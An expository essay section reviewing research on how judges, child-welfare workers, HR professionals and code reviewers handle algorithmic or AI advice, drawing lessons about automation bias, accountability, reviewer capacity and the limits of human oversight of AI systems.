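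## How professionals review AI output in their jobs

Judges, child-welfare workers and software engineers are trained, paid and must answer to others for their decisions, whereas someone approving an agent's requests on a personal project usually answers to nobody else. Research on these professionals shows what accountable people do with a machine's advice when the consequences are real, though it doesn't involve debates and much of it concerns simple risk scores. In courts and child welfare, professionals reject that advice much more often than Claude Code users refuse permission requests. Whether this improves decisions depends mostly on whether they have relevant information that the machine lacks and can recognize that it is relevant.

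### Bail judges and risk scores

In many American courts, a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score based on facts such as age and past arrests. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

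Whether these overrides helped is hard to tell, because a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have offended. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from differences between lenient and strict judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look unskilled just because they released more people. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

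By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

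Professionals can also override a recommendation because they have a different goal. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a risk score that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative punishment received one. The score did have some influence, since defendants who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed out. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky.

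Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so these judges weren't necessarily making mistakes. Debate experiments use questions with a known right answer, so they leave out overseers who understand the machine's advice but have a different goal.

### Who gets the blame

Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would have been harmless. The public hears about the new crime, but nobody learns that a prisoner would have been harmless if released. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection, because whoever designed the recommendation shares the blame.

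Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions even when it adds no new information about risk. Judges in Kentucky could already see defendants' risk levels before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new about them from the risk level.

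A recommendation could change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Suppose a judge believes a defendant has a 20% chance of offending if released. The penalty for a bad release is 10 points of blame, and the penalty for a strict decision is 1.5 points of complaints about crowded jails. The expected penalty for leniency is 2 points, which is more than 1.5, so the judge is strict. If a recommendation halves the blame, the expected penalty for leniency falls to 1 point, and the judge is lenient.

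Public scrutiny can push judges the other way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. The study covered only 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election, but its result fits the laboratory finding that accountable people tend to adopt their audience's views when they know what those views are.

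Overseers of AI systems may also find it safer to agree with the machine. A debate between two copies of the same model could remove that safety, because neither answer is obviously the official recommendation. The safety would return if one answer came from the system the company already relies on and the second model only raised objections. An overseer who wrongly sided with the objections would then have to explain why they had overruled the system. Experiments with paid judges can't show how much this matters, because nobody blames the judges for wrongly accepting or rejecting an answer.

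### Similar tasks for paid participants

Green and Chen gave paid online participants a task similar to a bail judge's. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarizes the research as showing that people who see a machine's predictions may improve but still do worse than the machine alone, and may use the predictions in ways that increase racial disparities.

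Both problems also appear in courts. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants with nothing at stake were therefore a fair guide to some of the mistakes that accountable professionals make.

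Online participants seem to have been a worse guide to how much risk scores would help judges. A risk score had improved the participants' predictions. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024) reports a trial that randomly determined which cases came with a recommendation, and the recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail any more accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a research review, concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Nobody gave the same cases to both groups, however, so differences between the scores or the defendants could also explain the contrast.

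### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a telephone hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from public records about the family. The county labeled the riskiest cases "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. Even so, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated only 66% of these cases.

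For part of the period, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, so they could see how staff had responded to the errors. Staff investigated 57% of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake.

Staff were better at spotting risks that the score had underestimated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reason, since the county offered the family services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

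The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which were often correct even when the score was wrong. They may not have noticed the fault. Someone who reaches their own conclusion from the records will tend to agree with the correct score, whatever number is on the screen. These workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who have always had a score would do as well.

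This is the most encouraging evidence about human oversight in any of these professions, but many of the errors were small. Staff also still investigated most of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, though some of those calls may have warranted investigation. Requiring a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged some overrides. In Virginia, judges could ignore a recommendation for an alternative punishment without giving a reason, because the original sentence still complied with the guidelines.

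De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that the same workers might behave differently with invented calls in a laboratory. If workers read the records more carefully when the allegations are real, an experiment would underestimate how well they catch errors. An experiment that also withheld the records, as most debate experiments withhold the story from judges, would remove the workers' main means of catching them.

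### Biased advice and the EU's oversight rules

A mistake is harder to catch when each case looks reasonable by itself. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias based on nationality.

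The Allegheny workers could compare a family's score with the family's records, but a recruiter usually has no similar check. If a man and a woman are equally qualified, recommending either one is defensible. A recruiter who reviews one pair at a time might never notice that the system has preferred the man in 80 of 100 such pairs. Reviewing each pair more carefully wouldn't help much, so a company would do better to assign someone to look for patterns across many decisions.

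The participants were professionals, but this was an experiment, so no real applicant could complain or sue. It shows that professional experience alone doesn't make people resist biased advice, but not how they would respond if their employer held them responsible for discrimination. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

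Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions explicitly (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

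These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

Paid judges could give a company useful evidence about whether its system's display lets people notice errors. But a recruiter may have a working override button and a manager who complains whenever anyone uses it, which an experiment with outside judges would not reveal.

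### Code review after output doubled

Risk scores predict what people will do, which nobody can know for certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found that people distrust machines on such prediction tasks and rely on them too much on tasks with an answer that can be found. Checking an AI system's code is the second kind of task, since any fault is already in the code for a reviewer to find.

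*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it into the main version.

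By April 2026, each active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

People didn't keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Combined with the growth in volume, these figures give a rough picture of how much code went through with little human attention:

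| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, so they hadn't stopped working. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

Meanwhile, the usual measures of quality changed little, so a manager could easily conclude that review was still working. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, in which a developer undoes an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total.

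Merge and revert rates can barely change even when reviewers miss many more faults, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and careful reviewers stop 15 of them. Developers merge the other 985, and their colleagues later notice and revert four of the five remaining faulty changes. Then the reviewers get busier and stop only five of the 20. Developers now merge 995 changes, including 15 faulty ones, but their colleagues again notice and revert only four because fewer people are reading the code. The merge rate has risen by one percentage point and the revert rate is still 0.4%, but the number of undiscovered faults has risen from one to 11.

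Merge rates have the same weakness as the approval rates for agents' requests, since most changes are sound. Reverts happen only when somebody discovers the problem, and counting them misses faults that developers fix with another change. He et al. estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

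These findings don't prove that the code got worse, since the AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people missed. Human reviewers also didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers seem to have had less attention to give to all code, including code written by people.

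The company may be unusual, because it placed no limit on spending for AI tools and had announced a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public software projects related to AI research. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

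### Time, capacity and colleagues

Bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally lasted less than five minutes, and the bail judge had usually decided beforehand from a written report. Khan and colleagues' debate judges averaged nine minutes or more. If overseers of AI systems worked as fast as the bail judges, many would not finish reading a three-round debate, and the experiments don't show how accurate a judge is after reading a third of one.

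Employers also limit how often an overseer can object. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. Investigating one family could therefore mean not investigating another. A debate judge can decide each question independently because the verdicts don't draw on a shared, limited resource.

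Real overseers often have colleagues to consult, whose advice can help or hurt. In the bail cases, a court officer could recommend overriding the algorithm, with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. A judge who knew this would learn less from an officer's recommendation to detain than from the same recommendation by an adviser who sometimes argued for release.

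Adding a second reviewer can also make the first one less careful. Suppose an AI tool and a human reviewer each catch 60% of faults, and their misses are independent. Together they catch 84%. If the human relaxes because the tool has already checked the code, and now catches only 30%, the pair catches 72%. This is still better than either alone, but the pair misses 28% of faults, when a manager who had measured the human and the tool separately would have expected 16%.
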